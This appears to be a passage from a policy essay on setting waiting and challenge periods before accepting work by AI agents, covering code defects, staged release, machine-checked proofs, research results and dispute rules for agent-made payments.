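*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) tracked such warnings over time, along with many about untidy code. Of 464,900 problems that AI tools introduced, 22.7 percent were still there in the latest version of the code. The share was 21 percent for problems less than three months old and 23 percent for those more than nine months old. Developers seem to remove most problems early and leave the rest for a long time, as the two-group curve would suggest. But a scanner can detect all of these problems on the first day, so they aren't latent errors. A buyer should run the scanner at delivery and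 keep the window for errors it can't detect.

### The late errors that agents repeat

*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on late errors. It describes a test built from 212 real cases in which a pull request did its job and passed review, but a later one repaired a defect it had caused. The repair came a median of 88 days after the original, and in one case after 1,215 days. For example, a contributor to Pytest, a testing tool, changed how it recognises certain folders. Twenty-three days later, users of conda, another popular tool, reported that Pytest was collecting files it should have ignored.

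The researchers gave the original tasks to 11 AI models without mentioning the defects. On average, the models completed 61 percent of the tasks, but only 15 percent without the later defect. The best model completed 25 percent without it. When told about the defect, the models fixed it 91 percent of the time, so the difficulty was noticing it.

These figures don't give the error probability for ordinary work, because every task was one where someone had already made a mistake. They do show that agents often make the same late-surfacing mistakes as people, which is another reason to start from human discovery curves. The 88-day figure excludes defects nobody has found yet. In a separate set of bugs, *SWE-sweep* (2026) found that the faulty lines had gone unchanged for a median of 481 days before the agents saw them, and the real fix came another 293 days later.

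A prompt to think ahead raised Claude Opus 5's score by 11 percentage points, but such prompts often made models worse at the original task. Popular add-on instructions for code review did not raise scores. A buyer gains more by naming specific dangers, such as a plan change just before renewal, than by asking for careful work in general.

### More code than people can examine

Xia and Miller point out that human speed used to limit both the writing and the reviewing of code. Agents have removed only the limit on writing. Google reports that AI produces 75 percent of its new code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 61 percent of agent pull requests have no recorded human review. In Popescu and colleagues' sample, developers merged the median Codex pull request half a minute after it was opened, although some may have checked the code beforehand.

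Suppose the billing company has 40 hours a week for examining code and each module takes four hours, so it can examine ten modules a week. If agents deliver 40 modules a week, the chance that a competent person looks at any one of them, q, falls to 25 percent. The best window for quick errors is then only 2.2 days. A longer window wouldn't help, because the backlog grows by 30 modules every week.

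The company does better to choose what to examine, because an hour spent on code that charges cards prevents more loss than an hour on an internal report. A large number of commits in a pull request is also a warning sign. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, within a project, merges with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a verified fix.

Skipping review seems harmful, though the evidence is modest. In Xia and Miller's data, each extra 10 percentage points of pull requests merged without review was associated with a hazard ratio about 6 percent higher for AI-written lines. That figure covers changes of every kind, and all the project characteristics they tested together explained only 6 percent of the variation between projects.

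### Staged release

Software companies already use new versions provisionally, through staged release. They give each one to a small share of users, watch it for a set time, and then extend it to more. If failures increase, an automatic rollback restores the old version.

AWS's *New Amazon Builders’ Library Article* (2020) introduced a detailed account of the practice by Clare Liguori, an engineer at Amazon's cloud division. Graphite, a maker of code-review tools, quotes the observation times that a typical Amazon release uses:

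| Stage | Shortest observation time |
|---|---|
| A first, very small group of servers ("one-box") | 1 hour |
| First group of regions | 12 hours |
| Each later group of regions | 2 to 4 hours |

Amazon also waits for a minimum amount of use, such as 100 requests to a particular function. A hundred requests will almost certainly trigger a fault that affects one request in 20, but they have only an 18 percent chance of triggering a fault that affects one in 500.

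These times suit faults that a machine can detect, such as crashes and slow responses. Automatic rollback is much less useful for silent errors, where the software gives a wrong result without reporting a failure. These made up 129 of Patel and colleagues' 212 cases. An ordinary monitor would record a double charge as two successful payments, so the billing company would need one that checks for two payments covering the same period.

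Staging limits the harm from common faults but delays the discovery of rare ones. Suppose the company makes 10,000 charges a month and needs three days to notice and stop a fault that makes every charge wrong. About 1,000 customers get wrong bills if everyone is on the new module, compared with about 100 if only a tenth are. But a fault that affects one charge in 500 takes an average of 15 days to appear among a tenth of the customers, and only a day and a half among all of them. The company should therefore use the small group briefly, then extend the module to more customers.

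Agents that deliver many changes a day can make staging less useful. AWS's *REL08-BP05 Deploy changes with automation* warns against releasing one change straight after another without time to observe the first. If five changes go out together and failures increase, nobody knows which to remove. AWS notes that a feature flag, a setting that turns one function on or off, lets a company switch off a faulty feature without rolling back the whole release. Neither a flag nor a rollback returns money the module has already taken, so the company also needs a list of affected customers and a way to refund them.

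### When a window expires early

The right to reject work becomes less useful as other code comes to depend on that work. *Decentralized Collaborative Knowledge Management using Git* (2018) explains that undoing the most recent commit is simple, but undoing an older one requires merging the reversal with everything added since, which may cause conflicts.

Even a trivial later change can make commits harder to separate. *The Impact of Systematic Edits in History Slicing* (2019) describes a commit to a widely used Java library that added the word "final" to declarations in 82 files. It overwrote lines that other commits had changed in 14 files, so anyone separating out this commit had to bring in 14 other commits as well.

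Reversals often come late enough to affect how long to wait before treating a patch as final. *Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction* (2018) found that Linux kernel developers reversed 2.8 percent of hand-written patches, after a median of 60 days. To reverse a patch that has reached the main version, someone has to write a second patch and explain why the first must be removed.

Suppose that returning the billing module would recover the $2,000 fee and the $1,000 bond. Each week the company's developers build two new features on top of the module, and each feature would cost $150 to rework if the module were returned. After ten weeks, the rework would cost as much as the return would recover, so the company would no longer gain by using its 90-day right of return, even though the right has almost three weeks left. If agents build ten features a week, the company reaches that point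 after only two weeks.

The company can keep a return affordable for longer by making other code use the module through one fixed interface and by keeping the old billing system in working order. It can also tell its agents not to build on work that is still open to challenge. The contract should also give the company a right to a repair or a lower price, because those remain useful after a return has become too expensive.

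### A schedule for the billing module

One waiting period can't suit crashes, wrong invoices and security flaws, so the company can set a separate one for each. The illustrative numbers below assume 10,000 charges a month, a mix of monthly and annual customers, and a module that the company will replace after three years.

| Period | Errors it is meant to catch | Length | What the company can still draw on |
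|---|---|---|---|
| Trial on copied accounts | Wrong totals in past cases | 2 days | Fee and bond; the module is off |
| Observation after launch | Crashes and failed payments | 48 hours | Fee and bond; automatic rollback |
| First billing cycle | Wrong invoices | 44 days | Fee and bond |
| First year of renewals | Faults in annual plans | 13 months from launch | Bond |
| Security liability | Flaws an attacker could use | 4 years from launch | Operator's insurance |

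The trial takes two days. On the first, the company runs last year's charges through the module without taking any money and compares the results with the correct bills. On the second, an accountant looks into the differences. Leaving the module idle costs $20 a day, so the trial costs $40. Since the expected loss is $1,000, the trial pays for itself if it reveals more than 4 percent of the possible serious errors. It could reveal the renewal fault if somebody changed plan just before renewing last year.

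The wait for crashes is 48 hours. On the first day, a tenth of customers use the module, and their 33 or so charges have a 97 percent chance of triggering a fault that breaks one charge in ten. On the second day, everyone uses it, and 333 charges have a 96 percent chance of triggering a fault that breaks one in 100. Each step lasts a full day to include overnight jobs. A company with 500 charges a month would need 20 days to reach 333.

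**Wrong invoices require a 44-day wait.** Every monthly customer receives a bill within 30 days and then has at least 14 days to read their card statement and complain. The company also compares all charges with its price list at the end of the cycle. Holding the fee until the 44 days are over, 46 days after launch, costs about $20 in interest. Waiting for a second cycle would cost another $13, which is worthwhile only if that cycle would reveal at least 13 percent of the possible serious errors. If the operator has to repair the module, the 48 hours start again, and the repaired part has to get through another billing cycle.

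The wait for renewals is 13 months because every annual customer renews once within 12 months, and the extra month leaves time for complaints. Locking up the $1,000 bond for that long costs $87, which is worthwhile only if it makes the operator more careful. Suppose skipping the renewal tests saves the operator $50 and raises the chance of a fault by 10 percentage points. If a fault has an 80 percent chance of surfacing and leading to a successful claim within 13 months, a $625 bond is enough to make skipping the tests unprofitable.

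An operator that delivers ten modules a month on this schedule would have about $160,000 tied up, compared with $360,000 if the fee and bond both had a one-year window.

**Security flaws need a four-year wait.** The module will run for three years, and the fourth year allows time to discover a data theft that happens near the end. If its flaws go unnoticed for four years on average, as vulnerabilities in open-source projects do, people will find only about half of them while the module is in use. Holding the $1,000 bond for four years would cost $320 and still cover only a small part of a serious leak, so insurance is the better choice. The operator's duty to repair flaws found by later scans with better models can end when the company retires the module, but the operator must remain liable for data already stolen.

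## Accepting AI research results

How long to wait before relying on an AI research result depends mainly on whether a computer can check all of it. Computers can check a formal mathematical proof completely, often within hours. When a result depends on data, a model or somebody's judgement, a computer can repeat the calculation but can't check whether the measurements were accurate or the model made sense, and errors of that kind can stay hidden for years.

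### A proof certified in a day

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, used to be the best-known open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing formal proofs. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need 590 days to read it.

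The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof a day after its release. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks:

- Experts had confirmed that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same file.
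- Two independent programs confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false one, assuming that set theory is sound.

The computer's part of this work was quick. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that all 175,187 parts of the code had compiled by the afternoon of the release, and that one independent checker checked the whole proof in 28 minutes. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a tool built on the same family of models that had found the proof, but the checkers are ordinary programs that give the same answer whoever starts them. If Claude had judged the proof itself, that would be a concern, because reviewers built on similar models tend to miss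 the same errors.

Checking the statement could have taken much longer, but mathematicians had already done it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) gave a formal statement of the hypothesis before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to make the proof easier.

Mistakes in a formal statement are easy to make. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but this version accidentally allows zero, which makes it false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a properly written statement. Nobody could prove this false version, but a different mistake could make a statement much easier to prove than the real theorem, and every checker would then accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

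Some statements also depend on thousands of lines of code. In November, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relied on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of these definitions. At 50 lines an hour, an expert would need nearly three weeks of full-time work to check 5,600 lines and five weeks to check 10,000.

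The waiting period for a machine-checked proof could be the time experts need to vet the remaining unvetted lines of its statement, plus a few days to run independent checkers. The extra checkers are useful because Lean has had a bug that could have let a false proof through. The length of the proof makes little difference to the wait, except that few people may have a computer able to run it. When Anthropic produced a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a blogger ran out of memory trying to compile it and needed access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

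### When the code proves something else

A paper that comes with Lean code hasn't necessarily passed these checks. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, about 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of those, or 13 percent, doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved every main result, but a buyer who released payment whenever the Lean code compiled would have paid for about 38 papers whose main theorems weren't in the code.

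Three of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code (less than 1 percent) have been retracted because of a sign error. But these papers had been public for only about a month. If their errors surfaced as slowly as bugs in the Linux kernel, about 9 percent would be found within a month, and three early retractions would imply about 30 wrong papers in all. Mathematics papers may well behave differently, and three is a tiny sample, so the low retraction rate is weak evidence of how many errors remain.

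### What the Clay Institute waits for

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each for solving seven problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), approved in 2018, requires a solution to appear in a refereed journal of worldwide repute. Mathematicians must then examine it for at least two years and generally accept it. If the institute thinks the solution deserves detailed study, a committee of at least three people, two of them experts on the problem, examines it again before the institute decides whether to award the prize.

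The two-year wait begins when a journal publishes the solution, not when somebody announces it, so it has not started for the Riemann hypothesis. If a journal published the proof a year after its release, the institute could award the prize in late 2029 at the earliest.

The wait works like a challenge window with no recourse after it closes, because the rules contain no procedure for taking a prize back. At 8 percent interest, holding $1 million for two years costs $160,000. If the only goal is to protect the money, the wait is worthwhile only if the chance of an error surfacing during it is more than 16 percent.

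The Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after a proof is published before awarding a Millennium Prize for it. That is plausibly long enough for errors to surface in a proof that people have written and checked by hand. After Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, a referee found a gap within months, and repairing it took about a year. But two years can be too short. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found the mistake in 1890. Under Clay's rules, Kempe could have collected a prize in 1881.

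The chance of an error in a machine-checked proof with a vetted statement is far below 16 percent, so the Clay Mathematics Institute needs other reasons to wait. It gives one in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published two weeks after Alpöge's release. The update acknowledges that the rules date from a time when formal verification was far less developed, but says their principles still hold because they concern understanding as well as correctness. The institute still values an unhurried evaluation.

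Experts' need to understand an argument is a good reason to require publication, but a weaker reason for a fixed two-year minimum, because more waiting adds little once they can follow it. Alpöge calls the argument "incredibly long" and expects others to simplify it greatly. Somebody has to simplify it before referees can read it, and the prize gives mathematicians a reason to try.

The strongest remaining reason for the wait is to settle who deserves credit, which no proof checker can do. Under the rules, the institute must consider whether a solution depends crucially on earlier published insights, and it may share the prize with whoever had them. People need time to read the proof, recognise their own ideas and object.

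A dispute over another of the seven problems shows how hard this can be. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations for moving fluids, and released a Lean version of its proof. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had worked privately on related questions for about a year, also using AI and building on work by two other mathematicians. OpenAI's agents started on 1 September, after the company heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the prize problems, and reached their result within 88 hours. The people involved give different accounts of their private conversations. OpenAI says it won't claim the prize, but if it did, the institute would have to settle that disagreement without help from the Lean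 code.

### A correct proof with two faults

OpenAI's work on quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, went through a slower check. In October 2026, the company gave a committee of five scientists a proof that the theory is mathematically well defined. By early November, other mathematicians were pressing the committee to publish the proof. Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the committee hoped to release the Lean version within a week but would withhold the 1,147 written pages for longer.

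The committee gave its verdict on 25 November. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer had verified the proof, so the hard question was whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it announced. The company's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the proof relies on.

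A sponsor who paid as soon as Lean accepted the proof would have paid before anyone noticed either fault. About a month was enough to find both, although the committee was unusually expert and had promised to look. Clay's prize wasn't at stake yet, because its rules require a complete solution and the other half of the problem, the mass gap, was still open.

Douglas and colleagues argue for holding such material back for a short, fixed period, so that it can be published with an account of what it establishes. But they don't think the group that applies such a policy should also set it, so they released the rest and marked it as unassessed. Publishing proofs with that label seems the better default, because it lets everyone, not just the committee, look for faults and borrowed ideas, and the sponsor can still hold back the prize.

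### Why retractions come late

Journal retractions are the best dated record of errors discovered in results that depend on data. Steen, Casadevall and Fang studied 2,047 retracted papers, mostly in medicine and biology, in *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?* (2013). Retraction came an average of 33 months after publication, with an average of 50 months for papers published by 2002 and 24 months for later ones. Journals may have become faster at retracting papers, but there had also been less time to find errors in the later ones. The same problem makes recent kernel code look better than it is.

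These figures are a poor guide to honest mistakes because most of the retractions were for misconduct. *Misconduct Accounts for the Majority of Retracted Scientific Publications* (2012) attributed 67 percent of them to misconduct, including fraud, plagiarism and publishing the same work twice, and only 21 percent to error. An AI agent's misreading of a column of data is more like error, and journals often correct papers with such mistakes or leave them alone instead of retracting them.

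In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a well-known paper linking high public debt to slow growth. Three years later a graduate student, Thomas Herndon, obtained their spreadsheet and found that a formula left out five countries. Reinhart and Rogoff acknowledged the mistake, but the journal did not retract the paper, so counts of retractions omit it.

Retraction can also come long after discovery. In 2022, *Science* reported signs of manipulated images in an influential Alzheimer's paper that *Nature* had published 16 years earlier. *Nature* retracted it in 2024. By contrast, *The Lancet* took less than two weeks to retract a 2020 study of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that some doctors were giving to Covid patients. Many scientists had examined the study as soon as it appeared, and the company behind the data would not let independent auditors see the data.

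So the waiting period for such a result should start only when challengers can get the data and the code. An AI agent can hand over both at delivery, along with a log of the analyses it tried and dropped, which human researchers rarely keep. A discovery like Herndon's might then take a week instead of three years. Errors in data collection would still take longer to find, because finding them usually requires new data.

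### Two years of review, then 60 hours

Experts can miss serious errors even after long scrutiny. HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, was designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Experts had examined it for two years. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that an AI model working with one researcher had found an attack in 60 hours, for about $100,000. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Strength is measured in bits, so halving a key's strength from 128 bits to 64, for example, cuts the number of steps needed to break it from about 2^128 to 2^64, a factor of about 18 billion billion.

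HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody had deployed it, so the harm was small. Keeping it provisional had worked, even though the reviewers had missed the flaw.

The HAWK result is a single success, and searches that find nothing rarely make the news, so we can't use it to estimate how often AI finds what experts miss. But it shows how a waiting period can become outdated. Two years without an objection was evidence that experts with the tools of the time couldn't break HAWK easily, but it was much weaker evidence about what a model nobody had yet tried on it could do.

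A standards body could require a minimum amount of searching for flaws as well as a minimum number of months. Before adopting a scheme, it could spend $100,000 on having the strongest available model attack it, and repeat the search when a much stronger model appears. If replacing a broken standard would cost $1 billion, a search is worth the money when it has more than a one in 10,000 chance of preventing that. If the search finds nothing, the body could justify a shorter wait for the easier flaws to surface, but it should be able to reopen the decision at any time.

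### Objections that turn out to be wrong

More searching for errors also produces more mistaken objections. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, and the model got 49 of the final answers right. Graders had first marked several of those answers wrong, but the errors were in the human solutions, and the model had found them. An arbiter who treated the human solutions as the standard would have confiscated the bond of an agent that was right.

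An objection by itself is weaker evidence of an error when the agent makes fewer errors. Suppose 2 percent of an agent's results are wrong, as in that test, and a reviewer objects to 80 percent of the wrong results and 5 percent of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 results, the reviewer raises 16 justified objections and 49 mistaken ones, so about three out of four objections are mistaken. If 20 percent of the results were wrong, four out of five objections would be justified.

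An objection should pause the waiting period without reversing the result. The agent's operator should get a chance to answer, and the arbiter should compare both arguments rather than favor the one that matches the expected answer. For a proof, the arbiter can ask the objector to name the line that fails. For a data analysis, both sides can run their calculations on the same file.

A mistaken objection is expensive under Clay's rules. If the institute can't decide whether a solution is correct, it may decline to award the prize. It can reconsider if new information emerges, but only after two more years, which would cost the winner another $160,000 in interest.

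### What to hold back

A research result can be public and in use while some of its consequences are deliberately delayed. The table lists suggested consequences to delay and when each should take effect.

| What to hold back | When to release it |
|---|---|
| Half of a prize for a proof | When experts have vetted the statement and independent checkers accept the proof |
| The other half | When a readable version is out and others have had a year to claim credit |
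| Use of a medical finding on patients | When it holds for patients whose data the AI never saw |
| Adoption of a security standard | When the strongest available models have searched for attacks and found none |
| Work that builds on the result | At once, if it names the result it depends on |

Paying half of a $1 million prize immediately and the other half after a year would cost $40,000 in interest, compared with $160,000 for holding the full prize for two years. A winner who has already received half may also be more willing to wait while the sponsor decides who deserves the rest.

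The wait before accepting a medical finding is better measured in new patients than in months. Suppose an AI agent studies a hospital's records and reports that a change in treatment cuts the share of patients readmitted within a month from 20 to 15 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of confirming a difference that large, a trial needs about 900 patients in each group. A hospital that enrols 150 patients a month would need 12 months, plus one more to follow the last patients. A group of hospitals enrolling 1,500 a month would finish in a little over two months. Until the trial ends, doctors should use the new treatment only within it.

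For more than a century, many mathematics papers have proved theorems "assuming the Riemann hypothesis", so that readers know which results depend on it. AI agents could label their results in the same way and list everything each one depends on. Without such a list, readers could miss how small risks add up. If a result depends on 50 earlier findings, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, there is a 39 percent chance that at least one is wrong. When somebody finds an error, they can use the list to identify which later results to suspend.

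## Accepting financial actions taken by AI agents

Payment systems already set different time limits for challenging different errors. The limit is 30 minutes for a mispriced share trade on a US exchange and 13 months for a British bank transfer that a fraudster tricked someone into making. These rules deal reasonably well with theft and obvious mistakes, but they rarely help a customer whose AI agent had permission to pay and chose badly.

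### The windows that already exist

The *Clearly Erroneous Rule* of IEX, a US stock exchange, gives a trading firm 30 minutes to ask for a review of a trade with an obvious error, such as the wrong price or number of shares. An official usually decides within another 30 minutes and can cancel the trade. For a trade outside normal hours in a share priced above $50, the price generally has to be at least 6 percent away from the previous sale to qualify for cancellation. Later price moves don't count, so a firm can't have a trade canceled just because it turned out badly.

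During normal hours, exchanges rely mostly on prevention, blocking trades outside a band around the recent average price. The US market regulator decided to allow fewer reviews where these bands already give similar protection (SEC, 2022).

A firm that makes a mistaken trade bears the loss unless the exchange cancels the trade. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent unintended orders in about 150 stocks for 45 minutes. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six of them, where prices had moved by at least 30 percent, and Knight lost about $440 million. The exchange IEX also uses a 30 percent threshold when it reviews errors in 20 or more stocks at once. A firm whose AI agent made thousands of moderately bad trades would therefore recover little of its loss.

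Card payments have a much longer dispute window. Most Visa cardholders have 120 days to dispute a payment, according to Chargeflow, a company that handles disputes for merchants. If the goods or services are due later, the 120 days start on the expected delivery date, with an outer limit of 540 days in some cases. Visa's *Updates and Clarifications to Dispute Rule Language* uses the same starting point when a merchant goes bankrupt before delivering. This suits errors that surface late, such as a lost hotel booking that the traveller discovers only on arrival. The merchant usually has the money by then, but its bank takes it back if the dispute succeeds, and bears the loss if the merchant can't pay.

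Regulation E sets the main rules for electronic transfers from a US consumer's account. *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* (Benton, 2025) explains that the customer has 60 days to report an error after the bank sends the statement that shows it. The bank then has ten business days to investigate. It can take up to 45 days, or 90 for debit card purchases in shops, only if it puts the money back in the customer's account in the meantime. If the bank can't prove that the customer authorised the transfer, it bears most or all of the loss.

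Customers can bear more of the loss the longer they wait to report it. Under eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, a customer who reports a stolen card within two business days of noticing the theft loses at most $50, and after that the limit is $500. If the customer still hasn't reported an unauthorised transfer 60 days after the statement, there is no limit on losses from further transfers that a report would have prevented. AI marketplaces could copy these stepped limits, which reward early reports without ending all of the buyer's rights on a single day.

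FedNow and RTP, the two US instant payment services, make every payment irrevocable. But under Regulation E, a consumer's bank must still refund an unauthorised payment, even if it can't recover the money from the other bank, as Benton explains in *The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, Regulation E, and Instant Payment Services* (2025).

Businesses have much less protection. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that a business and its bank can agree in advance on a reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the business generally bears the loss, even if nobody there authorised the payment.

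Since October 2024, banks in Britain have had to refund up to £85,000 to most individuals, very small businesses and small charities whom a fraudster tricks into sending a bank transfer. Victims have 13 months to claim and normally get the money within five business days, though the bank can withhold the first £100. The sender's bank and the recipient's bank each pay half, which gives both a reason to stop fraud.

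| Kind of payment | Time to contest it | Who bears the loss in the meantime | Does it cover an authorised agent's bad choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US share trade | 30 minutes, or up to 60 for extreme prices | The firm that made the mistake | Only if the price was far from the market |
| Visa card payment | Usually 120 days | The customer, until the card issuer gives a credit; then the merchant | Only if the goods don't arrive or aren't as agreed |
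| Electronic transfer by a US consumer | 60 days after the statement | The customer for up to ten business days, then usually the bank | Probably not |
| British transfer made under deception | 13 months | The customer for about five business days, then both banks | Not without fraud |
| Instant payment by a US business | None by right | The business | No |

### Permission to pay, but a bad choice

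Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a flight within all the limits its user set, but with a one-hour connection in which the passenger has to clear customs and check in their bags again. The ticket is almost useless, even though the price is right and the airline has done nothing wrong.

Regulation E offers customers little protection when an agent they authorized goes beyond its instructions. If a customer gives someone a card and permission to use it, and that person exceeds the permission, the customer is fully liable until they tell the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. The CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* mentions family members and co-workers as examples. Carelessness doesn't raise a customer's liability under the CFPB's guidance, so someone who writes a PIN on a card that a thief then steals can end up with more protection than someone who carefully instructs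 an agent.

Goodwin considers it largely settled that customers are also responsible to their bank for what their AI agents do, while CBA, an association of US consumer banks, says it is uncertain how these rules apply to agents. The regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation. An AI agent is neither, but the company that runs it is an organisation, so a court could well treat that company as the person the customer authorised.

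Customers who pay by credit card have more room to dispute a purchase. US law lets them dispute charges for goods or services that they didn't accept or that weren't delivered as agreed. Goodwin warns that a customer who merely dislikes the agent's choice may present the complaint as one of these disputes. The merchant then pays for the agent's mistake. Large merchants can pass this cost on to the agent's provider by contract, but small ones often lack the bargaining power.

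Visa released rules for agent payments on 18 April 2026 (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026, *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*). According to TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, the rules make the cardholder responsible for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". In July, Visa announced that agents had made real purchases from four merchants in Europe, using cards from more than 30 issuers. Visa links each of these purchases to a verified user and an explicit instruction.

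The dispute process for card payments has not yet adapted to AI agents. TinyFish, which sells software for web agents, found no category for agents' mistakes in Visa's or Mastercard's public guides. Dispute files have no place to record what the user asked for or why the agent chose as it did. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* traces part of the problem to an older distinction between purchases a customer makes and charges a merchant makes later with saved card details. A purchase an agent makes while its user is asleep fits neither description. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* describes the rules on fraud as reasonably adequate when the agent identifies itself properly, but notes that no special rule yet shifts liability for agents' purchases.

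Companies may also delete evidence too soon. Visa's rules require them to keep order confirmations for 120 days. If that period starts with the order, a company could delete the confirmation of a flight ten months away before the passenger discovers the impossible connection.

State of AI reports that in April 2026 American Express launched a purchase protection scheme for AI agents, limited to agents registered with the company.

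Google's AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent are technical standards that produce signed evidence of what the user approved, either a particular purchase or limits within which the agent may choose. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) notes that neither standard sets rules for refunds. The evidence would help a user whose agent broke an explicit price limit, but not the passenger, who never thought to mention customs.

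### The wrong Portland

ADRP, the draft dispute protocol that B. Stone submitted to the IETF, provides for such cases, but only between US businesses. Software settles disputes that have an exact answer, such as whether a signature is valid, and arbitrators settle the rest, such as whether the work suited the buyer's purpose. Stone cites data from Kleros, an online arbitration service, showing that about 40 percent of its cases were mainly about unclear instructions.

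| | Simplest transactions | Up to $1,000 | Above $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge window | None | 72 hours | 14 days |
| Fee to file a dispute | None | 10%, from $1 to $100 | 10%, up to $1,000 |
| Who decides | Nobody | A panel of AI arbitrators, within 4 hours | A panel of people, within 24 hours |
| Time to appeal | None | 12 hours | 48 hours |

An appeal costs one and a half times the original fee and goes to a panel of five, whose ruling is final.

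In Stone's example, a small business asks its agent to book a $250 hotel room in Portland, meaning Oregon, but the agent books one in Portland, Maine. The agent flags the problem, and the business pays $25 to file a dispute. The panel finds the instruction ambiguous, so it returns $175 to the business and lets the hotel keep $75. The business also loses half of its filing fee, which leaves it with a net refund of $162.50.

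The process was quick but divided the loss oddly. The buyer's agent chose the wrong city, yet the buyer and the hotel shared the loss and the agent's provider paid nothing. The process also depended on the agent reporting its own mistake. If nobody had noticed the mistake within 72 hours, the hotel would have kept the whole $250, even if the trip was months away.

The fee is low enough to make weak claims worthwhile. A buyer who would get back either $250 or nothing gains on average by filing whenever the chance of winning is above 9 percent. To prevent abuse, Stone suggests limiting each buyer's disputes to 0.5 percent of its transactions over 30 days. Applied literally, this limit would stop a business with fewer than 200 transactions in that period from filing any dispute.

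### An underwriter who pays when the agent fails

In April 2026, Hua and colleagues published the Agentic Risk Standard (ARS), a proposal for compensating users when an agent fails. ARS separates the agent's fee from the money the agent needs to do its job. When the user risks only the fee, as with a slide deck, holding the fee in escrow is enough. For a currency exchange, the agent needs the user's money before anyone can check the result, so ARS adds an underwriter, who takes on the risk for a premium.

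In their example, Andy's AI assistant hires an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars:

1. Andy's assistant and the agent sign an agreement that sets out the task, a $2 fee, the deadline, how to judge the result, and how long Andy has to make a claim.
2. The $2 fee goes into escrow.
3. The underwriter assesses the risk and asks for a 20-cent premium from Andy and $1 of collateral from the agent.
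4. Andy pays the premium and the agent deposits the collateral. If either refuses, the job can go ahead only if Andy agrees to bear the whole risk.
5. The assistant approves the release of the $10, and either Andy or the underwriter has to approve it too.
6. The agent makes the exchange and submits the bank's receipt.
7. An evaluator compares the result with the agreement. If the exchange went well, the agent gets its fee and collateral back. If it didn't, Andy gets the fee back and can claim his loss from the underwriter, up to an agreed limit. The agent may lose its collateral.

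The underwriter can approve an action in Andy's place, so the agent can act while Andy is asleep. The underwriter has a reason to look closely because it could lose up to $9 even after taking the collateral. At a premium of 20 cents per job, it breaks even if about one job in 45 ends in a total loss.

ARS doesn't define what counts as a failure, so the agreement must still specify a minimum exchange rate, just as the passenger would have to specify a minimum connection time.

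Hua and colleagues tested the design on 5,000 simulated jobs. Half of the jobs involved less than about $55, but a few involved far more. The chance of failure varied from agent to agent and averaged 15 percent. Each user estimated that chance from a noisy record of 100 earlier jobs and bought cover if the expected loss exceeded the premium. An agent's chance of accepting a job fell from 90 to 10 percent as the collateral rose. When an agent refused, the user went ahead without cover half of the time.

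When the premium equaled the underwriter's expected costs, 45 percent of users bought cover and users' losses fell by 61 percent. When the underwriter doubled the premium, only 13 percent bought cover and losses fell by 24 percent. Requiring collateral also prevented roughly 15 to 20 percent of failures, because some risky jobs never went ahead. This must have stopped some good jobs too, but the results don't include them.

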